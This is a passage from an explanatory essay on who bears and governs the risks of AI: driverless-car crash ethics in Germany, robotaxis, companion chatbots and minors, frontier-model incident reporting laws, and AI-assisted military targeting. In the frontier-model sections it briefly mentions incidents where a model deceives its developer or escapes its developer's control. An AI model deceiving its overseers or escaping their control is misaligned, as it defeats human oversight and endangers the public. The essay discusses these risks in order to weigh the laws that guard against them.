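The decree's rule on occupants came after a Mercedes representative suggested that the company's cars would protect their own passengers first. The rule forbids cars from disadvantaging pedestrians but doesn't require cars to favour them. A buyer who wants a car that protects its passengers first can't legally get one in Germany, no matter how many other buyers want one.

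The gap in the act comes from a disagreement within the commission. Some of its reasoning follows a ruling by Germany's constitutional court against sacrificing the innocent passengers of a hijacked plane to save others. But the commission also considered an argument for minimising deaths. Nobody knows in advance who will be in a crash, so if a program reduces every road user's risk equally, even its eventual victims had reason to want it.

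The condition that everyone's risk falls equally is important. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten times a year a car must hit either a lone cyclist or a group of five pedestrians. If the cars stay on course, they hit the cyclist in half of these cases and the group in the other half, killing 5 cyclists and 25 pedestrians. If they minimise deaths, they kill 10 cyclists and no pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 30 to 10, but cyclists' deaths double. Cyclists who always ride alone would have good reason to reject this program, even before they knew whether they would ever be in a crash. Neither the commission nor parliament resolved the question.

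A minister, not voters, chose the commission's members, which raises the question of what gave it authority over other people's lives. Defenders can answer that the commission only made proposals, that an elected parliament decided which to enact, and that courts can review the result. But parliament can also repeal the protections it enacts, so they still depend partly on the majority. Protections in constitutions and treaties are harder to change, and the delay is useful if voters are angry after an attack and will think differently a year later.

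The law of war has a better claim to authority than the German commission. Every recognised state, including Yemen, Afghanistan and Iran, has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Both the attackers' and the victims' governments have therefore consented to the rules, although some of those governments don't represent their people. An American majority that wanted to ignore the rules would be breaking a promise to other countries as well as changing its own mind.

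Fixed rules can also produce bad results in cases their writers didn't foresee. Goodall discusses a proposal for cars that avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might speed up for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle instead of braking and having a minor collision. A rule against sorting victims by age doesn't have this problem, because the car can always obey it. Absolute rules seem to work best when they forbid a reason for acting or a kind of act, and worst when they require an outcome nobody can guarantee.

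### Four uses of AI compared

How much these disagreements matter depends on what the people at risk can already do for themselves. The table compares four uses of AI, mainly under American law, as of early December 2026.

| Use of AI | Who bears the harm | Who was asked | Who must hear of incidents | Who can sue or vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military targeting by the United States | Mostly foreign civilians | US voters, through Congress | Congress, within 48 hours of an attack or hostilities involving US forces; the public, once a year | US citizens can vote; victims and their families can hardly ever sue |
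| Robotaxis in California | Passengers and other road users | Passengers, when they book; state regulators on behalf of everyone else | The federal road safety regulator, within days of a serious crash | Injured people can sue; residents who are adult citizens can vote |
| Consumer chatbots | Users, including minors, and sometimes people around them | Users, when they accept the terms | In California, a state office receives yearly figures from July 2027; the EU's AI Office hears of serious incidents involving the most capable models | Users and families can sue; minors can't vote |
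| Frontier model development | Potentially everyone | Nobody directly | A California state office within 15 days, New York from January 2027 within 72 hours, and the EU's AI Office | State attorneys general can enforce the reporting laws; voters elsewhere have no say in them |

The entries for robotaxis look best. An order that NHTSA, the federal regulator, amended in June 2025 gives companies five days to report a crash in which a robotaxi hits a pedestrian or someone dies. NHTSA publishes the data, although companies can ask it to withhold their descriptions of the crash as confidential business information. An injured pedestrian can sue the company much as she would sue a human driver.

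San Francisco has limited power over the robotaxis on its streets. In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares there around the clock, over objections from city officials. San Franciscans could vote for the governor who appoints the commissioners, but so could millions of Californians who would never encounter a robotaxi. A statewide majority therefore imposed a local risk, which is the kind of decision the affected-interests principle is meant to change. The commissioners could reply that one city shouldn't be able to block a technology that may save lives across the state.

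### Chatbots and children

SB 243, the California law on companion chatbots, lets someone injured by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't require them to report individual deaths, so a company could comply without disclosing a case like Sewell Setzer's.

Lawsuits can bring out some of this information. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of his mother's claims against Character.AI to go ahead, including product liability claims. But a lawsuit depends on a family looking through a dead relative's phone, finding the conversations and suspecting a connection to the death.

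Children can't vote, but they are much better placed than foreign civilians because their parents can vote and sue for them, and other voters care about them. Most people would probably agree that a 14-year-old who clicks "accept" has given little meaningful consent. California's law protects children whatever they or their parents want, by requiring operators to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. This is a small fixed protection, and a majority gladly adopted it.

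### Frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report.

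These laws mostly inform officials, not the people at risk. SB 53 exempts the incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary. Secrecy can be justified, since a full account of how someone stole a model might help the next thief. But voters can't do much with a report of "two incidents" that doesn't name the companies.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law also relies on state enforcement. Neither law gives people who are harmed a new right to sue, although they could still bring an ordinary injury claim if they could show what caused the harm. A right to sue would be pointless after a catastrophe that killed most people, so oversight of that risk has to work beforehand.

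The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice have ten days to report a death. The Act's requirement applies to any provider that sells in the EU, so it is one of the few rules in the table that can protect people outside the country where a company builds its models.

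### Military targeting

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI system that ranks job applicants in Berlin has to meet its requirements, but one that ranks targets for a European air force does not. The drafters reasoned that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating war. SB 53 has a similar but smaller gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the US federal government.

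International law has not filled the gap. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an agreement, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, and the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

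The 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any single country can block a deal (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". The consensus rule in Geneva gives a veto to governments, including those that build the weapons, but not to villagers who might die. Critics of the affected-interests principle fear that it would give a veto to everyone exposed to a risk.

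In the United States, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours when American forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, and the report must include the number of civilian casualties. Voters' main source of official information is the annual casualty report. The edition covering 2025, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April 2025. The previous year's total was two killed and two injured. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports that Congress received the 2025 edition on 10 August 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline of 1 May.

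The report does inform voters of deaths that they might otherwise have missed, but it has serious weaknesses:

- No one from the units involved visited the sites or interviewed witnesses, because the area was contested. Investigators relied on intelligence, images and public sources.
- For the strike near Saada, the text gives 47 killed and 68 injured, while the table gives 68 killed and 47 injured. Only the table's figures match the total of 153, since 5 + 80 + 68 = 153.
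- The Yemen figures don't distinguish between men, women and children, as Congress had asked.
- It doesn't mention AI at all, and nothing in the Center for Civilians in Conflict's list of required contents would oblige the department to do so.

The total also depends on whom the department counts as a civilian. According to *Pentagon*, an August 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific had killed more than 200 people since September 2025. The administration says those killed were smuggling drugs and calls them "narco-terrorists", while Human Rights Watch considers the strikes extrajudicial executions. The department reported no civilian casualties from its operations in the region in 2025. Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, quotes government officials who called the report "sickening". A voter who looked only at the total would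 not learn of this dispute.

Victims' families have little chance in American courts. The law that lets people sue the federal government for injuries excludes claims arising in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni whose relatives died in a 2012 drone strike, asked only for a declaration that the strike had been unlawful. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it considered decisions about such strikes a matter for the president and Congress. One of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed with the result but wrote that "congressional oversight is a joke" and doubted that anyone else would check the president.

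American nationality doesn't help much in court either. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over drone strikes in Yemen that had killed three US citizens, one of them a 16-year-old boy. Polls show that Americans care more about such deaths than about those of foreigners, but the families still had to rely on politics. Unlike a Yemeni family, an American family can vote and call its senator.

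### Neither information nor a vote

The two groups in the table with the least protection are foreign civilians near military targets and people who live outside the places that regulate frontier AI. For each group, the three views lead to different reforms.

Someone who trusts the majority would start by giving voters better information about foreign deaths. Congress could require the Pentagon to state whether an AI system had proposed a target, who had checked it and how old the images were. Congress could also require earlier reports. The casualty report for 2026, which should cover the Minab strike, is due in May 2027. Americans elected a new Congress in November 2026 without it, and without the Pentagon's own findings on the strike. Requiring the Pentagon to publish a preliminary report within 60 days of any strike that kills more than, say, ten civilians would make it harder to keep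 such deaths out of an election, though it wouldn't make voters give them more weight.

The affected-interests principle would change how the military deals with victims. Survivors could have a right to an interview, a reply within a fixed time and an appeal to someone outside the military. The US command for Africa already has an online portal where people can report civilian harm, and two of the six reports it acted on in 2025 came that way. Information from outside groups also led it to look again at a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018. It had already acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child, but it did not acknowledge the death of a teenage boy until 2025.

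Victims and their families could also have a right to compensation. The Pentagon can make payments to express sympathy, but it says they are "not required by law" and are not meant to compensate families for their loss. It decided that payments were not appropriate for any of the three Yemen strikes. The defence act for 2020 set the budget at $3 million a year. Divided equally among the 396 people killed or injured in those strikes, that would be about $7,600 each. A legal right to compensation would probably cost far more, which would give the military another reason to avoid civilian deaths, including any that voters don't notice.

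People who favour fixed protections would put limits on the strikes. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Such a rule would fit public opinion, since Americans strongly agree that machines shouldn't make life-and-death decisions without human control. It might not have helped in Minab, where a human may well have made the final decision using outdated images. A better rule would specify what the officer must check, such as whether recent images show children at the site, and forbid the strike if nobody has checked.

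Frontier AI needs different reforms from air strikes because the interests of voters and outsiders overlap more. Bombing a village abroad does Californians little harm, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. A selfish majority in California therefore has a strong reason to prevent one, which would also protect people in Kenya or Peru. This makes majority rule work better for frontier AI than for air strikes, provided that voters understand the risk. Publishing more of what developers report under SB 53 would help them understand it.

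Californians collect taxes and salaries from AI companies, so they may accept a gamble that Kenyans, who gain less, would refuse. Smaller disasters could also harm mainly other countries, for example if criminals used a model to attack hospitals with poorly protected computers. An agreement like the Espoo Convention could require a government to notify others before a company in its territory trains or releases a model above some level of capability, and to answer their objections, though no single country could stop a model. The agreement would slow development a little and might reveal commercial secrets.

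Those who want limits that no majority can waive have no equivalent of the Geneva Conventions to draw on for frontier AI. Nearly everyone agrees that armies shouldn't attack civilians on purpose, but there is no similar agreement on what chance of catastrophe a company may impose on the world, and no one has surveyed the public about it in a useful way. For now, any limit on that chance would come from a few experts or companies, so the objection about authority is much stronger here than in war. It would be easier to agree on rules about conduct, such as a ban on releasing a model that has escaped its developer's control.

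Foreign civilians near military targets have the strongest claim to fixed protections because voters discount their deaths, a hearing before a strike is usually impossible, and treaties that the United States has ratified already provide the authority to protect them. But these civilians have no way to make anyone apply the treaties to a particular strike, and neither the casualty report nor the agreement in Geneva gives them one.
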